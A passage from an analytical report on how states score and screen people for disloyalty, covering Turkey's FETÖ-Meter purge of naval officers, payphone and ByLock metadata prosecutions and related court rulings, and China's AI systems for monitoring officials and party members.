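| Relatives | A relative dismissed by emergency decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |

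An officer who scored below 1 stayed under observation. A score from 1 to just under 2 led to a thorough investigation, and a score from 2 to just under 3 led to suspension or dismissal. Dismissal was mandatory at 3 or above. Yaycı gave 10 as the highest possible score, but the top values for ByLock, a donation to a banned body and legal proceedings alone add up to 11, so the sheet must have capped the total or combined the points in some other way.

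An officer might have excellent grades, an early promotion, high marks from superiors, staff training, a spell as a general's aide and a NATO posting. If the points simply add up, that career scores between 0.75 and 2.5, depending on the value given to each item. The lowest score would mean only observation, but the highest is enough for suspension or dismissal, even without any link to Gülen.

Counting success against officers had some logic. According to Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), the movement had used sham trials to jail officers who opposed it and had then helped its own people into their posts. The system also looked for officers who had exactly the same number of right answers in military school exams. If the movement did advance its members, a fast career was evidence of membership, but only weak evidence, because any talented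 officer would also have one.

Some criteria treated the purge's own actions as evidence of guilt. A relative's dismissal could add 2.5 points, so if one brother lost his job, the other might too, and both dismissals would then count against their cousins. Pre-trial detention also added points, so arresting a suspect made him look guiltier. Being reported through official channels, the kind of evidence the Stasi depended on, added only 0.01 points.

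### Who ran it, and how a score ended a career

A new unit in the navy's personnel department began running the system on 11 September 2016. Yaycı chose the unit's staff himself. Turkut and Yıldız write that he picked officers who were close to him or whom prosecutors had charged in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases, mass trials over alleged plots against Erdoğan's government. Courts later overturned the convictions, and the government now blames the trials on Gülen's followers.

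Yaycı said that getting data was easy because a written request was enough. His unit collected records from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions, including 19 million lines of banking data and the call and internet records of about a million mobile numbers. Its only authority was an order from the navy's commander, and Turkut and Yıldız find no law that allowed the collection. The Turkish navy needed only letters and a spreadsheet to merge scattered records, which is what Nagawa fears AI will do.

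One dismissed officer said the navy asked the intelligence service whether he and about 2,000 other officers had used ByLock, then filed a criminal complaint without waiting for the answer. He said the navy suspended him once prosecutors opened an investigation and later dismissed him, and that the intelligence service eventually replied that it had found no trace of the app on his phone. Another officer said the navy's reasons for dismissing him were a master's degree from Purdue University in Indiana, a score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam, service as a military attaché and work on sensitive projects.

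These accounts come from interviews with ten former naval officers who had lost their jobs, had found refuge or applied for asylum in Europe, and denied any link to Gülen. The researchers found them through personal contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. The officers supplied copies of legal documents, which makes their descriptions of the procedure more credible, but ten people chosen this way cannot show how often the system was wrong.

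### Counting suspects and dismissals

Estimates of how many people lost their jobs because of the FETÖ-Meter differ nearly eightfold. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals up to late 2020 to it, "without exception". That cannot be right, because the air force was dismissing pilots within days of the coup attempt, weeks before Yaycı's unit opened, and Al-Monitor reported that the army would start using the algorithm only in March 2019. Statewatch's announcement of the same study, reprinted as EDRi's *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations* (2021), gives a figure of more than 13,000. This may be the 13,682 people the government removed from the armed forces by emergency decree.

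The lowest figure, 2,620, is the most believable. Güven reports on the exile news site Turkish Minute that this many of the navy's 3,934 expulsions by December 2020 were connected with the software. He gives no source, but an outlet hostile to the purge has little reason to understate the number. The software also had some effect beyond those cases. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish Defence Minister Akar* reports that when the total for all the forces stood at 15,153, the minister said the software had sped up dismissals.

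Officials supplied most of the wider totals, but often through outlets with a stake, such as Daily Sabah, which supports the government. Samanyolu Haber, a site linked to the Gülen movement, published the latest count of dismissals, which came from the defence minister, in *15 Temmuz sonrası TSK'da tasfiyenin bilançosu* (2026). The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile group, took the figures in *29,444 military members dismissed as part of Turkey’s post-coup purge* from a pro-government newspaper. Hürriyet Daily News published the General Staff's count of coup participants in *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt*.

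| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 810,000 | People profiled by September 2018 | Daily Sabah |
| 4,500 | Suspects identified in the navy by September 2018 | Daily Sabah |
| 2,620 | Navy expulsions tied to the software by December 2020 | Güven |
| 8,651 | Soldiers who took part in the coup attempt | Hürriyet Daily News |
| 24,008 | Dismissals from the armed forces by July 2026 | Samanyolu Haber |
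| 29,444 | Dismissals by 2021, with the gendarmerie and coast guard included | Stockholm Center for Freedom |
| 16,409 | Cadets expelled, whom the 29,444 leaves out | Stockholm Center for Freedom |

The 810,000 people profiled were serving and retired officers and their relatives. The army, navy and air force had about 351,000 members after the first dismissals, including conscripts, according to figures on a University of Plymouth blog, so more than half of those profiled must have been retired officers or relatives.

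The 8,651 participants in the coup attempt included 1,676 privates and 1,214 cadets. The armed forces have since dismissed about four people for each of the remaining 5,761 participants. The government set out to remove the movement's members whether or not they had joined the coup, so this ratio does not show that three in four of those dismissed were innocent by its standard. In July 2026 the defence minister promised to continue until nobody with ties to the movement remained.

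Two official figures give a rough idea of the errors in the wider crackdown, which also covered civilians. By May 2021 a state commission had ruled on 115,130 appeals, mostly from dismissed public servants, and accepted 14,072 (about 12 per cent). Critics doubted the commission's independence, so the true share of wrongful dismissals may well be higher. *Adalet Bakanlığı 10 yıllık FETÖ bilançosunu açıkladı* gives the justice ministry's ten-year tally, in which about 127,000 of the 720,580 people who faced legal proceedings were convicted. Authorities had reached decisions on 636,744 of them, according to Haberler's *FETÖ/PDY soruşturmalarında 720 bin 580 kişiye adli işlem yapıldı* (2026), so only about one in five decided cases ended in conviction.

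### Choosing a cut-off when loyal officers are expendable

Every cut-off trades false alarms against missed threats, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, describes how both harm a regime. A low cut-off flags loyal people, who come to resent the regime and learn that obedience does not protect them. A high one misses real enemies while the figures look reassuring. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens them. Their main example is China, which dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022 after protests in several cities.

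Turkey's military purge has not followed that pattern. The number of people purged had reached 21,650 by April 2021 and was still rising in 2026. Part of the reason may be that Anastasopoulos and Lian are writing about whole populations, in which millions of people locked in their homes can take to the streets. Turkey's dismissed officers number only a few thousand and no longer command anyone.

A ruler could also reply that errors are acceptable if they are cheap enough. Let q be the chance that an officer with a given score is disloyal, C the cost of losing a loyal officer, and H the harm to expect from keeping a disloyal one. Dismissing the officer has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C, and keeping the officer has one of q × H. Dismissal is the cheaper choice when

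q > C / (C + H)

If replacing a loyal officer does 1 unit of harm and keeping a disloyal one does 99, the ruler should dismiss anyone whose chance of being disloyal is above 1 per cent, even though this may remove up to 99 loyal officers for each disloyal one. Such a ruler would therefore accept the low precision that Bayes' rule predicts when screening for rare traits.

Erdoğan had reason to think H was very large, because during the coup attempt a special forces team flew to the resort where he was on holiday, with orders to kill him. But C varies by officer. If a fighter pilot costs 20 units to replace, the cut-off rises to 20/119, or about 17 per cent. A ruler who applies the same cut-off to everybody will lose many people who are worth the risk of keeping.

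The ruler still has to choose between two kinds of error, so the reply does not refute Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument. It does explain why some rulers will choose a very low cut-off and keep it. Whether that choice is sensible depends on whether C is as small as the ruler thinks.

### What the errors cost

Purged pilots were hard to replace. Aaron Stein writes in the Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems* that about two dozen F-16 pilots joined the coup attempt and that the air force purged more than 300 pilots, over half its total. The number of pilots per aircraft fell from more than 1.25 to 0.8. New pilots needed four years at the academy, about 15 months to qualify and at least three more years of flying with experienced pilots, and too few of those were left. The United States had no instructors to spare, and American export rules limited what Pakistan could teach.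 The government eventually threatened to revoke the civilian licences of 330 former pilots unless they returned for four years.

The purge caused only part of the shortage. The air force was already short of 554 pilots in May 2016, according to Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities*. The defence minister gave a lower count of dismissed pilots, 265, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Most of the dismissed pilots left before Yaycı's unit opened, so the FETÖ-Meter did not cause their removal. Their case still shows that accepting many false positives among people with rare skills can leave a force short of those skills, whatever method produces the list.

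Other officers were easier to replace. The forces had 32,451 officers in March 2016, and the first dismissals cut that by only 8 per cent. The number of generals and admirals fell much further, from 325 to 206. There were plenty of colonels to promote, but the senior ranks still took ten years to recover and were due to reach 334 in August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s senior military ranks rebuilt over decade* (2026). In Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense chief says military stronger as FETÖ purge continues* (2026), the defence ministry maintains that the forces are now stronger, partly because it has "restored critical personnel capacity", which implies that the capacity had been lost.

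Fear among the officers who remained is harder to measure. The dismissals caused so much unease in the navy that Yaycı toured its bases to explain the criteria. One of the ten interviewees attended a briefing of more than six hours, where Yaycı told the audience that his unit was looking for every tiny detail in their pasts. He said that an officer who said he had met his wife on a bus must be hiding his use of the movement's matchmaking service. At a later briefing, he spent almost half the time urging people to confess and name others. Another interviewee said that senior officers watched her face as they showed her pictures of captured soldiers, bound and beaten, and that one of them remarked that she seemed upset.

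Fear of this kind may not produce much obedience, because most of the criteria concerned things an officer could no longer change, such as the year of entering military school or a sister's bank account. The criteria that officers could still influence often treated ability as a warning sign, which worsens the trade-off between loyalty and competence. An ambitious lieutenant who had seen the card would have had reason to avoid English courses, NATO posts and outstanding reports.

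The system also gave its operators a chance to take revenge. A former member of Yaycı's unit told Turkut and Yıldız that the FETÖ-Meter used lists drawn up by defendants in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases. He said he had spent three months copying names from the lists into the personnel database, and that some of the officers named were dead. Another interviewee recalled a former defendant saying over dinner that the prisoners had made huge lists while in jail. The defendants had a strong motive to see members of the movement everywhere, and nobody independent checked their work, though the government could answer that the movement's victims knew its members best.

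Güven also repeats claims by a fellow exile, the journalist Adem Yavuz Arslan. Arslan says that Yaycı himself would score 5.8, that the system flagged the sergeant who wrote its software, and that ultranationalist officers it flagged did not face the same consequences as others. These claims come from opponents of the purge, who provide no documents to support them. They are at least consistent with the card, on which a successful career alone could earn more than 2 points.

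In May 2020 Erdoğan demoted Yaycı, who resigned two days later, according to Duvar English's *Rear admiral known with anti-Gülen stance resigns after being demoted by Erdoğan*. In his resignation letter, quoted in Duvar English's *Rear admiral who resigned after Erdoğan's demotion says he was set up*, he blamed "lies and slander via a plot". Yaycı's files did not protect him from demotion. Chun Doo-hwan in South Korea had soldiers and powers of arrest in addition to files.

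### The justice ministry's prediction tool

Turkey has since introduced a system that its government does call AI. On 26 June 2026 the justice ministry announced a tool that compares a case file with the ministry's records of "terrorist organizations" and predicts which one the case may be linked to. Bianet's *Justice Ministry introduces AI ‘terror group predictor’ for judges, prosecutors* (2026) reports that the stated aim is to prevent incorrect or incomplete records, and quotes a brochure promising "zero human error". The tool works on criminal cases in general, so officers and officials are only some of the people it could affect.

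The tool's purpose seems to have grown. In April 2025 the official in charge presented it as a way to correct data entry and improve statistics, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish government using AI tool to predict alleged ‘terrorist group’ links*. By June 2026 the ministry was offering it to every judge and prosecutor to help them make decisions. The ministry has not published the tool's false-positive rate or said what data it was trained on.

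Ali Yıldız, co-author of the FETÖ-Meter study, warns that a model trained on past Turkish terrorism cases would repeat their assumptions. The European Court of Human Rights has found that Turkish courts treated the use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of membership, and a model trained on their verdicts could do the same. Such a model would be harder to challenge than the FETÖ-Meter because it may have no readable list of scores like Yaycı's card, where anyone can see that a quick marriage counted for 0.05 points and argue that it should not.

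The tool could also put pressure on the judges who use it. More than 4,000 judges and prosecutors lost their posts after the coup attempt over alleged links to Gülen. The ministry has not said whether it keeps the predictions. If it does, it could compare them with the judges' rulings and see which judges most often rule against them.

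## Turkey's use of call records and a messaging app to find hidden networks

The FETÖ-Meter scored officers individually. Turkish police and prosecutors also looked for links between people using metadata, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. They believed that Gülen's movement ran secret cells inside the armed forces and the police. Metadata could in principle expose such a cell even if nothing in any member's file looked suspicious.

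The European Court of Human Rights' September 2023 judgment, *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, summarises an indictment that describes cells of at most five people who answered to a "brother" and did not know of other cells. Arresting one cell would therefore not lead police to the next. The movement allegedly monitored loyalty too. Temel (2019), in *Over 9,000 suspects netted in FETÖ payphone probe*, writes that investigators found several databases in which the movement had recorded which military personnel supported or opposed it.

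### Calls from the same public phone

According to confessions by former members, civilian handlers called the officers they looked after from public phones in markets and kiosks. Police therefore searched payphone records for officers who had received calls one after another. The Stockholm Center for Freedom says the search was based on the assumption that a handler would use one phone to call all his contacts in turn. If an alleged member appears in the records, prosecutors assume that the numbers called just before and just after also belong to people with links to the movement. They also treat regular calls from payphones as suspicious. Turkish Minute notes that the authorities do not have the content of the calls.

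This invented list shows an evening's calls from one kiosk.

| Time | Person called | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19.02 | Captain A | 35 seconds |
| 19.04 | Lieutenant B | 31 seconds |
| 19.05 | Lieutenant C | 38 seconds |
| 19.09 | Sergeant D | 13 seconds |
| 19.52 | A taxi firm | 50 seconds |

Police already suspect Captain A. The rule leads them from A to Lieutenant B, from B to C, and from C to Sergeant D. If one handler made all four calls, these soldiers may well form a cell. But the handler could have left at 19.06, and a stranger could have used the same phone to call D. Because the records show only which phone was used, D looks as guilty as the others.

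Turkish Minute's *Sergeant detained for making call from pay phone* describes a case of this kind, based on a report in the newspaper Sözcü. A sergeant had lost his mobile phone six years earlier and called it from a payphone to find it. Nobody answered, so he called his roommate, who was also in the military, and they spoke for 13 seconds. People later arrested as Gülen supporters had used the same payphone. Police detained the sergeant. The court released him until his trial but jailed the roommate he had called. The newspaper gave no reason for the difference, and there may have been other evidence against the roommate.

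The chance of such a coincidence depends on where the phone is. If one call in 50 from a city kiosk goes to a soldier, there is about a 4 per cent chance that a stranger called a soldier just before or just after the handler's call. Outside a barracks, where half the calls might go to soldiers, the chance is 75 per cent.

A repeated pattern of calls is much better evidence. The Constitutional Court of Türkiye's *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding No Violation* (2023) describes the case of Murat Albayrak, whom a court had convicted of belonging to the movement's secret military structure. The evidence included a witness and records of 24 consecutive calls and 46 individual calls to him. Strangers are unlikely to produce that record by accident, although it doesn't show what the callers wanted. In March 2023 the Constitutional Court found no violation of his right to a fair trial.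 It noted that a judge had authorised access to the records and that the defence had been able to challenge them.

Between March 2017 and February 2019, police detained 9,352 people in the payphone investigations, according to an indictment that Temel cites. Courts remanded 3,631 (39 per cent) of them in custody, and another 735 suspects were still at large. About 46 per cent of those detained invoked a "remorse law", which offers lighter sentences to suspects who help the authorities catch others. So many confessions suggest that police had found a real network, but the law also gives an innocent officer facing years in prison a reason to confess and name somebody else.

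On 22 February 2019, prosecutors ordered the arrest of 295 serving members of the armed forces, including three colonels and eight majors, according to *Turkey Orders Almost 300 Military Personnel Arrested Over Alleged Links With Coup*. Prosecutors still use payphone records. Daily Sabah's *15 detained in FETÖ probe targeting land forces network* (2026) reports a payphone case from March 2026. In July, a court jailed 16 people in an investigation of alleged handlers within the police, according to Anadolu Agency's *FETÖ'nün güncel yapılanmasına yönelik operasyonda yakalanan 16 zanlı tutuklandı*. Prosecutors in that case combined payphone records with bank records and a memory card from a secret witness.

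### How ByLock users became suspects

Turkey's intelligence service gained access to the messaging app ByLock's server, in Lithuania, in early 2016 and found 215,092 registered users, according to the Yalçınkaya judgment. Users did not have to give any personal information to register, so the authorities had to identify them. They searched Turkish internet providers' records for connections to the server's nine IP addresses, then matched those connections to phone and broadband subscribers. By March 2017 their list covered 129,862 users.

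The authorities had good reasons to associate the app with the movement. The intelligence service reported that about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered concerned the movement's affairs. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, who included Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. They also found that 5,922 of the 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret structure in law enforcement had used the app. If everyone charged was a member, ByLock use would have identified 68 per cent of them. But this calculation is partly circular, because prosecutors charged many people with membership for using the app.

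The list also contained people who had never used ByLock. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that other software had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge. Removing these numbers cut the list by about 9 per cent. According to DW, the chief prosecutor said he would ask courts to release nearly 1,000 people unless there was other evidence against them. Bianet reported that Emre İper, a newspaper accountant, had by then spent 266 days in jail. Farooq, in the Boston Review, describes a lawyer in Istanbul who was on the list because he had an app for calculating prayer times.

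Even if every remaining name was correct, only 91 per cent of the people on the original list had used the app. The share who were disloyal must have been lower, unless every user was disloyal.

### From a connection to a conviction

The authorities suspended Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher in Kayseri, a week after the coup attempt. About six weeks later, a police report named him as a ByLock user. Another report classed him as an "orange" user without explaining what the colour meant. Police did not produce a detailed report on his account until 2020, after his conviction had become final. It listed six contacts and two messages. He had introduced himself to one teacher, and another had written "Hello teacher" to him. He had also received group emails, some of which praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government.

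His conviction did not depend on any of these messages. Turkish courts reasoned that only members could use ByLock, so using it proved membership, whatever the user wrote and to whom. Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* cites an Italian human rights group's review of 118 indictments, which found that ByLock was the most damning and often the decisive evidence in 78 of them.

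The European Court of Human Rights accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial app and that its use could suggest some connection with the movement. But under Turkish law, the crime of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation requires knowledge and intent, and the Turkish courts had presumed both from use of the app alone. The European court found that this violated the ban on punishment without law. It also found that the trial was unfair, because the defence never got the raw data and the Turkish courts did not explain why. It found a violation of freedom of association as well, because the Turkish courts had held membership of a lawful trade union and a teachers' association against the applicant.

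The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) put the number of similar pending applications at about 8,500. The European Court has since found the same problem in a case combining 239 applications. The court in Kayseri nevertheless upheld Yalçınkaya's conviction again in September 2024, according to Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative.

On 5 May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights extended its reasoning to a case without ByLock. Şaban Yasak had supervised students in the movement's educational network, and a Turkish court had sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. Yeşil's *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (2026) lists the evidence: testimony from former members, his job, a bank deposit of 2,000 lira, and records of phone contact with other suspects. In *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), the European court held that the Turkish courts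 had not established whether he had kept up his links with the organisation knowing what it had become. The vote was 11 to 6, according to the European Criminal Bar Association's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). The dissenters thought that whether evidence proves intent is a question for the right to a fair trial, which was not at issue in the case.

Turkey's Constitutional Court also ruled in 2026 that a ByLock user's conviction was unsound. It said using the app could raise an initial suspicion but could not replace proof of the elements of the crime, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Constitutional Court faults Gülen-linked conviction based mainly on ByLock app use*. This is compatible with the court's acceptance of payphone records in the Albayrak case. That case concerned how police had obtained and analysed the records, and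 call records that are lawful evidence can still be insufficient to prove guilt.

These judgments make it harder to imprison people because of metadata, but they do much less to stop a government from using it to decide whom to promote or whom to keep away from tanks and aircraft. For those decisions, a ruler may be satisfied with the initial suspicion that both courts allow.

### What network analysis can find

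Network analysis represents people as points and the contacts between them as lines. Link prediction software uses the known lines to estimate which other pairs of people are already connected or will be later. It would rate a connection between two colonels who have never called each other as more likely if they had six contacts in common than if they had none.

In *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2003) tested this idea on physicists. They took five fields of physics, recorded who had written papers together from 1994 to 1996, and tried to predict which new pairs would do so from 1997 to 1999. In general relativity, 486 active authors could have formed about 117,000 new pairs, and they formed 400. A random guess would be right 0.34 per cent of the time. The best method was right about 16 per cent of the time, the highest figure for any of the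 five fields. That is nearly 50 times better than chance, but about five out of six predictions were still wrong.

Newer methods with richer data should do better. But physicists publish their collaborations, so the researchers had complete records to learn from and could check every prediction. A security service that predicted a link between two plotters might never find out whether it was right.

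Software can also look for unusual clusters, such as officers from different bases who contact each other far more than their jobs require. This is better at finding a large organisation than a small group, because there are so many possible small groups. A force with 10,000 officers contains about 830 million billion possible groups of five. Even if only one in a trillion looked unusual by chance, the software would flag more than 800,000 innocent groups.

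The timing of calls gives further clues. A handler who calls the same officers every second Thursday leaves a regular pattern. A burst of calls between commanders at three in the morning could mean a coup, but it could also mean an exercise, an accident or an earthquake.

An AI program with access to duty rosters, leave records and training plans could work out that two majors called each other because they were organising the same exercise. But it would also dismiss contacts between majors who were organising both an exercise and a coup.

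### Why colleagues are hard to catch

Six officers on one general's staff might, for example, exchange an average of 40 calls and messages a day, with a standard deviation of 10 because their workload varies. If plotting added five messages a day, the average would rise to 45. A threshold of 45 would cause false alarms on about three in ten ordinary days. But five messages a day between two officers who live in different cities and have never worked together would stand out.

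The most dangerous plotters often have legitimate reasons to talk to one another, so their contacts don't look unusual. President Yoon's dinner with his generals in October 2024 would not have stood out, because they dealt with one another as part of their jobs. Metadata could have shown that the dinner took place, but not what he said there. A coup also needs far fewer organisers than participants. Most soldiers who take part may learn of it only when they receive their orders, so software would find no earlier contacts between them and the plotters.

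Turkish investigators had an easier problem than finding out whether anyone in the armed forces was planning something. They were looking for members of an organisation they already knew, former members could explain how it worked, and they had initial suspects whose connections they could trace. The first payphone operations took place in March 2017, eight months after the coup attempt.

Investigators who start from known suspects may still not find a plot in time. The US National Security Agency once collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls and searched outward from numbers it linked to terrorism. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program*, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a US government watchdog, found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown terrorist plot. The records mainly supplied more leads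 about suspects investigators already knew, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

There is no well-known case of a government discovering a coup plot in advance from metadata alone, though a security service that had done so might keep it secret. The Turkish government says its intelligence service was sharing ByLock data with the police and other institutions by May 2016, two months before the coup attempt. The data did not prevent the attempt, but this is weak evidence that such data cannot reveal a plot, because ByLock had shut down early that year and the authorities were still matching accounts to people in 2017.

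Even a complete list of ByLock users would have revealed little about the plot. If all 8,651 soldiers who took part in the coup attempt had used the app, they would have made up only 4 per cent of its registered users, and the connection records would not have distinguished them from other users, such as schoolteachers. According to the official account, the warning on 15 July came from an army major who went to the intelligence service's headquarters that afternoon and told staff about a plan to seize their chief.

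## China's AI systems for watching officials and party members

Chinese authorities are building systems that routinely search the kinds of bank and phone records that Turkey's navy collected on its officers after a coup attempt. Most of these systems belong to the Communist Party's discipline inspectors, who work under the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) and investigate party members for corruption and political disloyalty. The evidence for the best-known systems varies greatly in quality.

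| System | What it examines | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero Trust" | Officials' money, property and contacts | One news report, mostly from unnamed sources |
| Hefei loyalty tool | Party members' faces, brain signals and skin | The institute's own announcement, since deleted |
| Xuexi Qiangguo | Use of a political study app | A peer-reviewed study by researchers who used the app |
| Zhejiang bidding monitor | Public tenders | A state television documentary |
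| Language models in discipline inspection | Subsidy claims and company records | A think-tank commentary |
| DeepSeek tools in the army | Intelligence and battlefield data | Procurement notices and military research papers |

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies built the AI system Zero Trust, according to the South China Morning Post's early 2019 article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relationships. The software looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. It estimated the chance that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level.

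Discipline officers spent many hours marking suspicious items in existing data to train the system. Some officials falsify their records, so the software also checked sources against each other. For example, if a county had paid for a village road, the software could call up satellite images to help check where the money had gone.

From 2012 the system caught 8,721 government employees in embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of funds or nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A discipline official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said the main purpose was to "save" people at an early stage of corruption. His staff checked every result themselves. One of the researchers said the software was usually right but bad at explaining how it had reached a conclusion.

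Only 30 counties and cities used Zero Trust, most of them poor and far from the centres of power. Another researcher said the rollout was limited to avoid large-scale resistance from officials, especially the most powerful ones. Even so, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had switched it off by early 2019.

Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from people who worked on the system. One of them said only that local governments "may not feel quite comfortable" with it. Some officials also objected because no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026), in the Chinese journal article *Practical Challenges and Optimization Pathways of Digital Intelligence Empowerment*, repeat the claim that the system closed because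 it was too efficient, but they give no source and so do not independently confirm it.

The 8,721 cases also don't show that the software caught an unusual number of people. Between 2012 and early 2019, the party disciplined more than 1.4 million members and government employees across China. The 30 places made up about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. At the average rate, ordinary methods would have produced about 14,000 cases there. This comparison is crude, since poor counties have fewer officials than rich cities, and the 30 places did not all use the system throughout the period. Nobody has published how many honest officials the software flagged.

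### The Hefei tool

Zero Trust looked for misconduct, but in 2022 the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute, said it could measure something much closer to loyalty. On 30 June, the day before the party's anniversary, it posted a video about a device that combined readings of facial expressions, brain signals and skin conductivity, which rises when people sweat. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* describes the video, in which a researcher sits in front of a screen, takes a test and receives a score. The institute said the device could show how well party members concentrated on political education and absorbed it. It also spoke of measuring how grateful they felt to the party and how far they followed its lead.

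Asia Financial, citing a report in The Times, adds that the institute had monitored 43 party members, all from its own research team. Online critics called the project high-tech brainwashing, and the post soon disappeared, as The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people’s loyalty* also reported. The Internet Archive preserved a copy of the text.

The copy is good evidence that a state institute made the claim, but there is no public evidence that the device worked or that any party committee adopted it. The science of reading beliefs from bodily signals is weak, and the 43 colleagues were the wrong people to test the device on. Researchers can measure a loyalty test's detection rate only if they know that some of the people taking it are disloyal. If one party member in 100 is disloyal, a group of 43 has about a 65 per cent chance of containing no disloyal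 members. Any disloyal member of the team also had a strong reason to hide it. At most, the trial could have shown who was paying attention, and a secret critic may pay closer attention to the leader's speeches than some loyal members do.

### Xuexi Qiangguo

The study app Xuexi Qiangguo ("Study the Powerful Nation") measures displays of loyalty on a much larger scale. The party's propaganda department released it in January 2019, and it had more than 180 million users by June 2020, according to *The Platformization of Propaganda* (Liang, Chen and Zhao, 2021). It is hardly an AI system, since it shows everyone the same official news and counts points. However, it gives each user a score that colleagues and superiors can compare. Party members must join study groups based on their party branches and cannot hide their profiles from the group.

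When Liang and colleagues studied the app in 2019, users could earn up to 59 points a day, including 27 from quizzes and 25 from reading, watching videos and using local channels. Some users wrote online that their employers criticised or fined people who earned fewer than 30 points a day or came last in their group. A user could reach 30 without believing any of the material. Spending 12 minutes on six articles and 18 minutes on six videos earned 24 points, logging in and opening a local channel added two, and eight correct answers in a quiz that supplied hints added the last four.

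Some users paid for services that offered 40 to 50 points a day of fake study. Police in Jiangxi province detained a man who sold cheating software for about $13, according to a 2019 news report reposted by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile. Other users earned their points honestly but used the app to watch television dramas or learn Spanish.

The scoring rules are well documented because Liang and colleagues registered accounts and used the app. They also examined 5,574 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, to learn how people responded. These posts cannot show how common cheating was, because Weibo removes sensitive material and its users censor themselves.

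A high score is weak evidence of what a person believes, because someone who secretly hates the party has the strongest reason to keep it high. A low scorer may be a dissident or a busy nurse. The scores are better evidence of who will do a dull daily task when ordered to, which is a kind of obedience. They could also discourage dissent without identifying anybody, by encouraging the preference falsification that Kuran describes. An official who sees 20 colleagues with high scores may feel alone, even if half of their points came from cheating software.

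The app may also collect more than study scores. The Hindu reported in 2019 that the Open Technology Fund, an American internet freedom group, had found that the app had much more access to users' phones than apps normally have. That access could reveal more about a person than a quiz, though the finding does not prove that the party used it to judge loyalty.

### Language models and the discipline inspectors

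The CCDI has made AI and data analysis part of its official plans. In January 2026 its annual meeting called for faster work on a "digital discipline inspection and supervision system", according to the communique translated in Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*. The communique also told inspectors to remove "two-faced people", whose words and actions do not match, and to correct officials who wait and do nothing as a change of leadership approaches. President Xi Jinping said at the meeting that the party must appoint politically loyal officials, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. Inspectors are therefore acquiring these tools while under orders to find hidden disloyalty and stalling, but the communique does not say that they should use software for either task.

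The uses officials have publicised concern money. In January 2025, inspectors in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, after an AI system flagged several public tenders. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, citing a documentary by the state broadcaster, reports that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of review committees. A local official said there were too many tenders for people to look at each one. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) lists the case in a database of AI incidents.

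Inspectors in the city of Suihua also used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to analyse old-age subsidies in March 2025, and found payments to three dead people. Stefanie Kam describes the case in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. She also writes that DeepSeek traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, and that this would have taken three months by hand, but she does not say where this happened or who measured the times.

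Some cases that officials present as technological successes may have involved little AI. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the investigation of Li Yong, a former general manager of a state oil company. Investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for bribery. Yang calls the comparison data analysis and does not say that an AI model did it.

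Gong, who works at a digital supervision laboratory in Chengdu, recommends building the party's political requirements into the rules that algorithms use to screen data and issue warnings. The recommendation appears in *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization*, which the party newspaper Guangming Daily published in June 2026. One of the article's examples is a warning when an approval takes an abnormal length of time. This could expose a clerk who is waiting for a bribe, but also an official who is delaying approval because they object to an order. Gong names no working system that does this, so the article is evidence only of ambition.

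Wang and Li are more cautious. They warn that language models can invent precedents and can lead inspectors to misclassify a case by misquoting the law. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and inspectors can look up a law, but it would be harder to check a model's opinion that an official is two-faced.

### How corruption files can enforce loyalty

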